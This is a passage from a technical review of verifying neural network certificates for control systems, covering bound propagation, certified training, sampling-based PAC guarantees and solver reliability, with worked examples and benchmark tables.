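ab ≤ a₁b + b₀a − a₁b₀.

Suppose the slope is x and the speed is 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Their product is at most 0.25. Over the whole interval, a₁ = 1 and b₀ = 0, so the inequality gives the bound 1 − x. Its mirror image gives x, and averaging the two gives 0.5, twice the true maximum. On the left half of the interval, a₁ and b₀ are both 0.5, and the bound becomes 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5x − 0.25 = 0.25, which equals the true maximum. The mirror-image inequality gives the same bound on the right half.

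*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies linear bound propagation to networks of smooth units such as tanh. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer, and each matrix depends on the state x. The method starts at the last layer and multiplies in one layer at a time, relaxing each product by replacing it with linear bounds. It approximates the dynamics with a first-order Taylor polynomial and a guaranteed bound on the error, so the proof still covers the original equations. It then multiplies the gradient by the dynamics and relaxes that product too. Each relaxation loosens the result a little, and deeper networks and larger systems require more of them.

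### What the run times show

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. They also ran dReal on the same trained networks.

| Hidden layers | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
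| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The first two rows show a speed-up of more than 300 times. The table also separates the number of regions from the time spent on each. The largest network required only 9,142 regions, but each took about 16 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond in the row above. This network has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers, so the time per region grew roughly in proportion to the number of those weights.

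By contrast, the four networks with two hidden layers of 64 units took between 1.66 seconds and 36 minutes to verify, and the difference was almost entirely due to the number of regions. The case with three million regions is most likely the cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), the only one of the six systems with four state variables.

Bound propagation has made network size a much smaller obstacle than it was for SMT solvers, but the number of regions to check still grows with the state dimension. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on second and third derivatives to speed up branch and bound, yet states that the cost still grows rapidly with dimension and can make verification intractable.

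### Training networks that are easy to verify

Two networks can satisfy the same condition but take very different amounts of time to verify. Counterexample-guided training removes violations at individual states but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the domain into boxes and train with a loss that penalises the guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each box. After each pass through the boxes, the program splits those that still fail. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

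At the end of training, between 94% and nearly 100% of the boxes passed without further splitting, depending on the system. α,β-CROWN then finished the proof, starting from the boxes that training had produced. Verifying the quadrotor, which has six state variables, took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier method, and the certified region of attraction was 16 times larger. In a harder version, the controller has to estimate the state from measurements, which gives a closed loop with eight variables. Verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times larger.

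In eight dimensions, a 164-fold increase in volume corresponds to stretching the region by a factor of only 1.9 in each direction. The region fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues set out to cover. The speedup depends on reusing the training boxes, since without them the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Even with them, it examined 2.7 billion regions, roughly a million per second.

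For an inverted pendulum, their final check needed 12 further regions with a strong motor, but 14,196 with a weak motor that has to swing the pendulum up gradually. The system has only two state variables in both cases, so the difference comes from the dynamics.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs no separate verifier. At every training step, the program passes whole sets of states through the network and encloses all possible outputs. The sets are zonotopes, which are projections of higher-dimensional cubes. The loss uses the worst value in each enclosure, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier conditions hold. The condition on the surface B = 0 is difficult to check because the surface moves whenever the weights change. The program has to enclose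 the surface again at each step by splitting the state space and discarding pieces that cannot contain any part of it.

The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, whereas Fossil took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. On systems from the same family, a sum-of-squares tool took 0.8 seconds with four variables, 7.7 with six and 67.8 with eight.

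The slowest benchmark for set-based training, at 19 seconds, had only two state variables, but its dynamics contain an exponential. A nonpolynomial system with nine variables took 1.1 seconds. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that how complex the network must be depends more on the dynamics than on the dimension. The high-dimensional benchmarks also seem fairly easy. For the linear system with four variables, a network with no nonlinear layer was enough, so a flat surface separates the safe states from the unsafe ones.

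For a given number of pieces enclosing the surface B = 0, the computation needed for one training step provably grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of state variables. The proof doesn't bound how many pieces a difficult system needs or how many training steps it takes to reach zero loss.

### Learning the whole safe region

Another line of work aims for the largest possible region and then tries to verify it. An ordinary Lyapunov function usually certifies only part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes all of it, by a function W that is 0 at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, tends to 1 at the edge, and satisfies

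∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. The earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³ has a simple solution. With W = x², the left-hand side is −2x²(1 − x²), so the equation holds with Ψ = 2x², and W reaches 1 exactly at the true edges, −1 and 1.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) first train a controller and a network for W to satisfy this equation. They draw samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarge the training domain whenever converging trajectories leave it. A second stage removes counterexamples. On the cart-pole, the second stage alone never produced a certificate that passed verification.

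For systems with two state variables, an extended version of α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds, whereas dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. Verifying the cart-pole, which has four state variables, took 21 hours. Verifying a planar quadrotor, which has six, took 58 hours, and that proof covers much less. It shows that trajectories cannot leave one particular sublevel set, but not that they converge.

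The two-stage method's largest reported gain is also on the quadrotor, where its region is about 150,000 times larger than that of Shi and colleagues. However, the larger region had passed a search for counterexamples, while the smaller one had been proved by a verifier. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, longer searches still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition, so the candidate is not a valid certificate. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, which is evidence about the controller but not a proof.

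Shi and colleagues verified a cart-pole in 2.7 seconds, compared with the 21 hours above, even though the number of state variables is the same in both cases. Their system runs in discrete time, so the verifier doesn't need gradients, and their network had been trained for tight bounds. Their certified region was also more than 200 times smaller.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, pursue the same goal for safety. The value function in reachability analysis gives the worst constraint violation from each state under the best possible controller, so it identifies the largest set of states that a controller can keep safe. Older methods computed it on a grid, which is practical only for a few state variables, and earlier neural approximations came without proofs. Yang and colleagues add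 adversarial and verification-guided training, and align the network's activation patterns (which units are on or off) to speed up verification. They obtained verified functions for all nine tasks in Cersyve-9, their benchmark of commonly used control problems.

### Systems with a helpful structure

The largest verified systems avoid the growth in regions because their dynamics have a special structure. A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Traffic is often monotone, since adding cars to one stretch of road does not reduce the number on another.

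Take a road with 1,000 segments, where the traffic on segment i follows

xᵢ⁺ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.4xᵢ₋₁ + u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1,

and no traffic enters the first segment from behind. If every segment is at 10 and u is 1, the next value is 10 on every segment except the first, where it is 6. By monotonicity, every state with at most 10 on each segment also stays at or below 10 for ever, whatever u does. A single evaluation of the dynamics proves this, and it would do so equally well for a million segments.

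Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extend this principle to learned barriers. They use networks that are monotone by construction and check the barrier conditions only at the lowest and highest corners of each cell in a partition, because conditions that hold at those corners hold throughout the cell. Their largest example, a network of oscillators laid out like a power grid, has 13,659 state variables. Certifying it took 13 minutes and 13,666 calls to a simulator. A traffic network with 1,000 variables took nine minutes, but a biological model of the same size took almost four hours, so here too the running time depended more on the dynamics than on the number of variables.

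The method requires monotone dynamics but does not check for them. The user has to know from physics or the system's structure that the dynamics are monotone, because the method uses only simulator outputs. The unsafe set must also be "upper closed", which means every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. A limit on traffic density has this form, but a tree in a drone's path does not, because the drone is safe again once it has passed the tree. The claim that simulator calls grow only linearly with the dimension assumes that the number of cells doesn't grow with it.

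Alavi and colleagues argue that monotonicity is not a narrow assumption, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, the embedding can lose too much information to be useful. Suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees about the origin and moves it 10% closer to the origin. Every trajectory converges to the origin, but a monotone embedding tracks upper and lower bounds for each coordinate separately, and the gap between these bounds grows by 27% at every step.

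Symmetry can also reduce the amount of verification needed. A drone's ability to avoid a tree doesn't depend on where in the forest the tree stands, so Bhave and Khound express the drone's state relative to one obstacle and train one barrier to use for every obstacle. In principle, verifying that barrier once covers every map, however many obstacles it contains. For this to work, the relative coordinates must contain enough information to predict how they will change, or the proof must allow for every possible value of the missing information.

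When the planar aircraft approaches an obstacle from below, it can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, but from above it can use its engine. A barrier given the distance to the obstacle but not the direction cannot distinguish these cases. In tests that started below an obstacle, this barrier led to collisions from 16 of the 65 starts where braking alone would have been enough to avoid one. A barrier also given the direction led to collisions from 5 of them.

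Bhave and Khound also assume that one control input can satisfy the constraints for all nearby obstacles at once, and their method treats obstacles as stationary spheres. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the coordinates they use contain everything the proof needs, but they checked the barrier only at sampled states. The required condition held at no less than 99.9% of the sampled states away from hovering and at 99.1% when hovering. They note that other shared barriers, such as networks that many robots use to avoid each other, have not been formally verified either.

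### The largest systems by late 2026

| Work | Largest system | State variables | What was established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | cart-pole | 4 | control barrier function proved |
| Li and colleagues, two-stage training | cart-pole | 4 | arrival near the target proved |
| | planar quadrotor | 6 | confinement to one set proved |
| | quadrotor | 12 | simulated trajectories only |
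| Shi and colleagues | planar quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | convergence proved, discrete time |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | nonpolynomial benchmark | 9 | barrier certificate proved |
| Bhave and Khound | quadrotor | 12 | sampled states only |
| Alavi and colleagues | oscillator network | 13,659 | barrier certificate proved, if monotone |

Without special structure, proofs for learned certificates stop at around ten state variables. Dai and colleagues' mixed-integer method completed a proof for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but the proof covers a neural network fitted to simulated motion. The limit is hard to locate partly because, as Cao and colleagues found, high-dimensional benchmarks are scarce and nearly all polynomial.

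Results for larger systems often rest on weaker evidence. *SCORE* (2026) reports a region of attraction for a system with 500 state variables, but its guarantee is statistical and comes from a random search for violations. In its comparison, neural certificates checked by SMT solvers failed beyond two variables, and sum-of-squares methods failed at 20. The test system was linear, and standard software can compute a quadratic Lyapunov function for a linear system of that size. The failures therefore reflect the limits of these general-purpose methods more than the difficulty of the problem. They also depend on the network, since Fossil certified the linear system with eight variables in most runs.

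### What complexity theory says

Deciding whether any input in a box makes a ReLU network violate a linear condition is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but today's verifiers can take exponential time to find one or rule it out. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm is possible, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

The worst-case hardness result is a poor guide to small control systems because it concerns networks whose number of inputs can grow. When the number of state variables is fixed, a network with a single hidden layer is much easier to verify. For example, 64 ReLUs have 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off in principle, but if they form a single hidden layer and the system has two state variables, at most 2,081 can occur, because 64 straight lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With six state variables, the limit is about 83 million.

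### Verified systems and deployed ones

An ordinary quadrotor has 12 state variables and a robot arm with seven joints has 14, not counting those for the motors, flexible parts or errors in the estimated state. Both systems are slightly larger than those for which general methods have proved certificates. A certificate can still cover part of such a machine's behavior, such as its motion in one plane, if engineers can justify ignoring the rest.

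Controllers that act on camera images pose another problem. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, but these add no state variables because the image depends on the drone's position and orientation and on the scene. If there were a formula for the image, the verifier could treat the camera as one more layer between the state and the controller. That formula would have to cover lighting, weather and every object in view, and the network would be far larger than those in the table. None of the systems in the table has a controller that acts on camera images.

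The eight-variable quadrotor suggests a more practical design. Its controller uses an estimate of the state based on measurements, and the proof includes the estimation error among the state variables. If a camera network supplied the estimate, engineers could keep the certificate small by treating the network's error as a disturbance of limited size. The proof would then hold only while the error stayed within that limit, and engineers would have to support the limit with tests on images.

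## How certificates fail outside the sampled or checked states

For systems with more than about ten state variables, developers usually check a certificate at sampled states instead of proving that it holds throughout a domain. When a verifier does finish, its proof covers only a domain chosen in advance. A certificate can therefore fail in three ways. Its conditions may not hold at a state between the samples, the system may reach a state outside the domain, or the system may start inside a fully verified domain and leave it.

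### Violations between samples

Suppose the domain is [−1, 1]⁶ and a condition fails only inside a small cube of side 0.02. The cube fills 10⁻¹² of the domain, so a million random samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Trajectories may still pass through it often, because a controller steers the system towards particular states.

Samples can add up to a proof if one knows how fast the condition can change. Let g(x) be a quantity that must be negative, such as dV/dt, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, which means that g changes by at most L times the distance between any two states. Lay out a grid so that every state in the domain is within a distance r, the covering radius, of some grid point. If g(xᵢ) < −Lr at every grid point xᵢ, then for any state x and its nearest grid point

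g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ| < −Lr + Lr = 0,

and the condition holds everywhere.

In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the quantity to check is dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. Its slope is at most 1.09 in magnitude for |x| ≤ 0.8, so L = 1.09. Eighty grid points from −0.79 to 0.79, spaced 0.02 apart, give r = 0.01 and a required margin of about 0.011. The 72 points farthest from the target meet this margin, which proves that V decreases at every state with 0.08 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.8. The eight closest points do not meet it, so the states nearer the target need a separate argument, as they do with SMT solvers.

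Sampling [−1, 1]ⁿ so that each state is within r = 0.01 of a sampled point in every coordinate takes 100ⁿ points. That is 10⁴ points for two state variables and 10¹² for six. At a million evaluations per second, checking them all takes about 12 days for six variables and 32 billion years for twelve. Branch and bound needs fewer pieces, but their number also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

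*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) presents the covering argument as a theorem for systems whose equations are unknown. The data come from running a simulator for one step from each grid point. If the system is deterministic, the conclusion holds with certainty rather than with some probability. The difficulty is L, which depends on the unknown dynamics. An estimate of L from neighbouring samples may be too low, because the samples can miss the steepest place, and the proof may then fail between grid points. For a network with known weights, one can compute an upper bound on L from the sizes of the weights, but it is often far too large. Doubling L halves the usable r, which multiplies the number of grid points by 64 in six dimensions.

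Uniform sampling also wastes most of its samples when the region that matters is small. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that the region of attraction they found for a cart-pole fills less than 1% of the training domain. Their two-stage training therefore draws samples from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. They still regard samples as insufficient for certification and run a verifier afterwards.

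### States beyond the domain

In the same example, where dx/dt = −x + x³, every sample between −0.8 and 0.8 passes except the target, where dV/dt is zero. At x = 1.1, dV/dt is about +0.51. The state moves away from the target and, according to the equation, reaches infinity after 0.88 units of time. A state that starts at 0.9 is also outside the sampled range but converges, and the samples alone cannot be used to distinguish these two starts.

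The function's value alone also doesn't show whether the certificate holds at a given state. V(1.1) = 1.21 looks as ordinary as V(0.8) = 0.64. Far from its training data, a ReLU network continues along a straight line and a tanh network levels off, whatever the system does there. Engineers can catch some of these cases by storing the certified level, here 0.64, with the function and treating any state with a higher value as uncertified. But a network that slopes downwards outside the domain may give a distant state a value of 0.5, so the software must also check that the state is in the domain.

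Bhave and Khound prove that if the barrier conditions hold on the checked domain, their vehicle avoids obstacles until it first leaves that domain. In their simulated flights, a quadrotor left the domain once, for seven time steps. It tilted by 29.6°, about one degree beyond the range they had sampled, because the controller could satisfy the obstacle constraints only by relaxing its limits on tilt. The quadrotor did not collide, but it lost the guarantee during a difficult manoeuvre, when the guarantee would have been most useful.

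### Trajectories that leave a verified domain

A proof that V decreases throughout a box does not show that trajectories stay in the box. Take V = x₁² + 10x₂² on [−1, 1]² and the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Then

dV/dt = −2(x₁ − 2.5x₂)² − 7.5x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so a verifier would confirm the Lyapunov conditions on the whole box. Yet a trajectory from (0.9, 0.9) leaves the box after about 0.03 units of time and gets as far as x₁ = 2.02 before it turns back. V falls all the way, because the shrinking x₂ counts ten times as much as the growing x₁. The state returns only because the same equations happen to hold outside the box. If there were a wall at x₁ = 1, the system would hit it.

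The largest sublevel set that fits in the box is V ≤ 1, an ellipse that reaches 1 along the x₁ axis but only 0.32 along the x₂ axis. It covers about 25% of the box, and the theorem guarantees convergence only from states inside it. Trajectories from some states in the remaining 75% may also converge, but the certificate doesn't show which states those are.

In an introductory example from their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues check that V decreases over a box from −2 to 2 in each of two variables. The tool can answer "verified", which means that the inequality holds at the states in the box. The tutorial treats separately the question of which of those states converge. The share of the box filled by the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside it tends to shrink as variables are added, even for a perfectly round V. The largest ball inside the box fills 79% of it in two dimensions,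 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. As with an excluded ball, the figure to quote in a safety case is the size of the sublevel set.

### What clean samples prove

Without a Lipschitz constant, samples can still bound the probability of a violation. Suppose someone draws N states independently from a distribution P after training has finished, and none violates the condition. By the same calculation as for 3,000 clean test runs, the probability that a new state from P violates it is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so ten thousand clean samples give 0.03% for both a pendulum and a quadrotor.

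A violation region that fills 0.03% of a domain may still be wide. In six dimensions, a cube with that volume is 26% as wide as the domain.

The 3/N rule does not apply to the training samples, since training has removed the violations there. The scenario approach, a method from robust optimisation, allows for this when each sampled state puts a convex constraint on the certificate's parameters. A barrier that is a weighted sum of v fixed functions can meet this requirement. In the version that Samari and colleagues give, the violation probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

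N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + v + 1).

With 20 weights, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this comes to 8,806 samples. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where β is the chance that the samples were misleading and ε is the share of violations still possible.

Training a whole network isn't a convex problem. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) works around this for systems with random disturbances by first training the controller and certificate by any convenient method, then adjusting some of the parameters with a linear program over randomly sampled states. This scales better than the paper's alternative, which trains with guaranteed bounds, but it leaves a small set of states where the certificate's conditions may fail. The paper's bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely applies only if the conditions hold in that set too.

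Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, avoid this gap by sampling whole trajectories. They draw N starting states from P, record a trajectory of T steps from each, and train a network on these trajectories. During training, the algorithm tracks a subset of k trajectories that would have produced the same network on their own. The others made no difference, so one more trajectory probably wouldn't either. A new trajectory that violated the certificate's conditions would have changed the network, so such trajectories must be rare. The resulting upper bound on their probability is never below k/N, so if 20 out of 1,000 trajectories are in the subset, the bound is at least 2%.

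This bound covers all T steps together but no later ones. With a finite horizon, V can even rise towards its level on the unsafe set, provided that it cannot reach that level within T steps. If V is 1 higher on the unsafe set than on the starting set and T is 100, V may rise by almost 0.01 at every step, and the system could enter the unsafe set at step 101.

Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that one could skip the certificate and check directly whether the sampled trajectories are safe. They prefer a certificate because it may help in designing controllers. But the direct test can be stronger evidence of safety. A thousand safe trajectories bound the failure probability at about 0.3% with 95% confidence, while the bound in the example above is at least 2%.

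### The case for statistical guarantees

The best argument for PAC bounds is that they assume little. The user must be able to sample from P, but does not need a description of P, equations or a Lipschitz constant. The number of samples also grows slowly as the required confidence rises. In the example with 20 weights, lowering β from 5% to one in ten billion less than doubles it. If an operator's missions actually start from states drawn from P and last no more than T steps, the trajectory bound is close to what a safety case needs, because it limits the chance that the next mission violates the certificate.

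Formal checks can also reject valid certificates. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) uses a statistical method, split conformal prediction, because solvers and bound propagation often give loose, conservative bounds on neural barriers. The method sets aside some samples for calibration. In its basic form, a program scores each of, for example, 999 calibration states by how badly it violates a condition, and takes the 990th smallest score as the threshold. A new state from the same distribution then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, averaged over possible calibration sets. An engineer can use that threshold as a safety margin.

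The main weakness of the scenario approach, as Samari and colleagues note, is that rare but critical violations remain possible. Reducing ε tenfold takes ten times as many samples, and reducing it to zero would take infinitely many. The approach therefore suits claims like "fewer than one violation in a thousand" much better than claims like "fewer than one in a billion".

### Why the guarantee weakens in use

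Many PAC guarantees cover a single step. If the chance of a violation at the next step is at most ε from every state, the chance of completing K steps without one is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps per second, this lower bound falls to 0.25% after one minute. The system may do far better, but the samples no longer guarantee it. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of an hour without a violation would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly 100 million violation-free samples by the 3/N rule.

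The multiplication is valid only if ε applies at every state the system can reach. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) samples states and disturbances at random. With 20 parameters and a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading sample, its formula requires about 700,000 samples to show that all but 1% of states have at most a 1% chance of violating the barrier condition at the next step. After that step, the states no longer follow the distribution of the samples, and the system may have moved into the 1% of states that the guarantee doesn't cover.

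*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee for one fixed state from a guarantee that holds at all states at once. It gives the second, stronger guarantee for barriers that are linear in their parameters, and extends it to k steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) shows how to stop the guaranteed probability from declining as steps accumulate. If the system is heading for a target set that it cannot leave, only the steps before it arrives count. With ε = 0.001 and at most 50 steps to the target, the system arrives with a probability of at least 95% and is safe from then on, provided the target set is invariant.

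A change of controller can undermine a bound even over a single step, because it changes which states the system visits. If the new controller makes no region more than c times as likely as it was under P, the violation probability is at most cε. A controller that keeps the system in 1% of a uniformly sampled domain can raise c to 100, which raises a bound of 0.03% to 3%. If the controller holds the system at a single point, no finite c exists. Safety filters cause a similar shift. They intervene when the main controller is driving the system toward the boundary of the safe set, so the system can spend much of its time near that boundary, where a small error in the barrier matters most.

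A barrier can satisfy its condition at almost every sampled state and still fail in states the system often occupies. Bhave and Khound trained one barrier on nine numbers that describe a quadrotor's state relative to an obstacle. Near the barrier's boundary, its condition held at 99.97% of randomly sampled states, but at only 69.6% of states where the quadrotor was hovering without rotating. The barrier relied on torque to slow the quadrotor's rotation, which can't help when the quadrotor isn't rotating. Random sampling almost never produces a rotation rate of exactly zero, but a real quadrotor hovers much of the time. Bhave and Khound predicted this failure from the equations and then tested for it.

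One response is to test the certificate on the states the system actually visits. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for systems with random disturbances, where the certificate B is at least 1 on unsafe states and should not rise on average. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λδ after each step, where δ is the observed change in B and λ ≥ 0 is a weight chosen before the step. If the barrier condition holds, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during a run. With λ = 5 and a steady rise in B of 0.02 per step, the score reaches 20 after 32 steps. An alarm at 20 is good evidence that the condition has failed, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that it holds, since the run may not have visited the states where it fails.

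### Measured violation rates

In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) measured how often unverified neural barriers are wrong on 15 simulated systems. They sampled states that each barrier classed as safe, then simulated the system under a controller that always chooses the input that raises the barrier's value fastest. Their false-safe rate is the share of these states from which the system broke its constraints.

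Derajić and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network. The first used only the equation that the ideal barrier satisfies. The second added examples of safe and unsafe states found by a standard random search over control inputs. The third added examples found by their own search, which considers only extreme inputs such as full thrust or no thrust. The table shows average false-safe rates for six of the systems.

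| System | State variables | Equation only | With random search | With extreme inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Double integrator in the plane | 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 88% | no safe set found | 0.16% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 76% | 56% | 1.17% |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 22% | 0.61% | 1.00% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 5.8% | 1.2% | 1.07% |

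Neither the number of variables nor the training loss predicts the error rate well. For the pendulum, four of the five networks trained on the equation alone marked no state as safe, and every state the fifth marked as safe was unsafe. These networks failed because many useless functions satisfy the equation, including any constant that is low enough.

The best method's average false-safe rate was at most about 1.2% on each of the 15 systems. For the quadrotor, that is still about 11 failures per 1,000 random starts from the supposedly safe set. Derajić and colleagues' examples also cover only a limited number of steps ahead. If the search stops after one second, a fast vehicle two seconds from hitting a wall counts as safe, even if it can no longer brake in time.

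These rates apply to one controller, to starting states spread over a box, and to a limited simulation time. Derajić and colleagues give no error bound for the learned function and rely on simulations like these to validate it. They also tested the method on a real mobile robot, which avoided pedestrians in all ten trials. On their own, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

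A barrier that violates its condition at some states can still be useful. Bhave and Khound simulated vehicles that started close to an obstacle and moved quickly towards it. The learned barriers for the planar aircraft and the quadrotor classed 118 of these starts as safe, and none led to a collision. A hand-designed barrier accepted more starts when tuned to be less cautious, but with that tuning, between 19% and 36% of the starts it accepted ended in a collision. The learned barriers were clearly more reliable in this test, though 118 runs without a collision are still consistent with a failure rate of about 2.5%.

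High coverage figures for a formal check also need careful reading. For Bhave and Khound's point mass, the check certified 99.6% of boxes at side 0.00125. The domain spans 3.6 units of distance from an obstacle, so a vehicle crossing it passes through at least 2,880 boxes. If the uncertified boxes were spread evenly, the vehicle would pass through about 11 of them.

### Extracting a valid set from an imperfect certificate

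A candidate that fails on part of its domain may still prove something about the rest. For a Lyapunov function, the simplest repair is to lower the certified level. Suppose V = x² is proposed for dx/dt = −x + x³ on the region V ≤ 1.21, or |x| ≤ 1.1. Apart from the target, the violations begin at |x| = 1, where V = 1, so every level below 1 gives a valid region. Lowering the level safely requires a proof that the smaller region contains no violations away from the target. A random search that finds a violation at x = 1.05, for example, shows only that the level must be below about 1.10.

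*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) repairs invalid barriers during training. The barrier is piecewise linear, and extra variables measure how far it falls short of each condition. The algorithm first reduces these shortfalls to zero, which makes the barrier valid, and then enlarges the safe set. The guarantee is deterministic, but a valid barrier can still have an empty safe set, so a reader needs to know the set's size as well as whether the barrier is valid.

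Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, start from a trained network, work in discrete time and take B ≤ 0 as the safe side. Their algorithm first uses bound propagation to find a set of allowed states where B(x⁺) ≤ γB(x) for some γ > 0, so a step from any of these states with B ≤ 0 leads to another state with B ≤ 0. It then looks for a connected piece of the region B ≤ 0 entirely inside this set. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the boundaries between linear regions are flat, so the algorithm can find the whole piece by moving between neighbouring regions, much as Ren and colleagues' method does.

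A third check is necessary because a discrete-time system can jump between separate regions where B ≤ 0. Suppose B ≤ 0 on the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 3 to 5, and an obstacle occupies everything beyond 4.5. If each step adds 4 to the state and B has the same shape on both intervals, every state in the first interval satisfies the inequality with γ = 1. But a system that starts at 0.8 moves to 4.8, which is inside the obstacle. Vaisi and colleagues rule this out by proving that B is positive everywhere around the chosen piece, at least as far as the system can move in one step.

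Vaisi and colleagues need a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop to calculate that distance, and they use an estimate of 0.8 for their pendulum. The pendulum's equations imply a higher value. The next angle is the current angle plus 0.01 times the angular velocity, so two states that differ by d in both variables can lead to angles that differ by 1.01d. The proof concerns a network fitted to these equations, but an accurate network should have a similar constant. The distance formula has enough margin to cover an error of this size, but a safety case should use a proven bound for the constant.

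The method certified a set for the pendulum in about 9 seconds and one for a bicycle model with three state variables in about 18. In both cases the inequality held at every allowed state, so the examples show that the algorithm can find an invariant set inside the allowed region, but not how well it works when a barrier violates the inequality at some of those states. The algorithm may also return nothing when a valid set exists. The time needed to search for the connected piece grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Even with two variables, doubling the hidden units from 32 to 64 made the search about four times slower.

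## Whether the verifier and the deployed code can be trusted

If a verifier reports that a certificate's exact conditions hold over the whole domain, that result applies to a running controller only if four other requirements are met. The verifier's input files must describe the problem the engineer intended. The solver must not return "unsat" when a violation exists. Rounding in the solver's calculations must not hide a violation. The deployed code must compute the same outputs as the network the verifier analysed, or outputs close enough that the proof still holds.

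### From an inequality to a query

Most neural network verifiers read the network from a file in an exchange format called ONNX and the property to be checked from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that neither format has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what a file means. The ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, essentially as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently, and nobody can prove which interpretation is right.

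A VNN-LIB query can only specify a search for a violating input, so users have to negate their property by hand. Suppose an engineer wants to check a barrier on −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 but types x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2. No number satisfies both, so the solver correctly returns "unsat", meaning no violation exists, for every barrier, including useless ones. An easy safeguard is to send the solver the domain alone and confirm that it finds a state there. Another is to submit a barrier known to be wrong and confirm that the solver finds a violation.

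Solvers also make mistakes. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that z3 in its default settings answers "unsat" when asked for a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and has four elements, even though the full set qualifies. This shows that a mature and widely used solver can be wrong on a simple question, and that users may not notice. The error doesn't cast doubt on any certificate, because queries about barriers contain no finite sets. A bare "unsat" gives users nothing to check, unlike a counterexample, which they can test by evaluating the conditions at the state it gives.

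### Why the order of additions matters

A double-precision number holds 53 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2⁵³ fits exactly, but just above 2⁵³ only the even ones do. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore rounds to 2⁵³, and the order of the operations changes the result:

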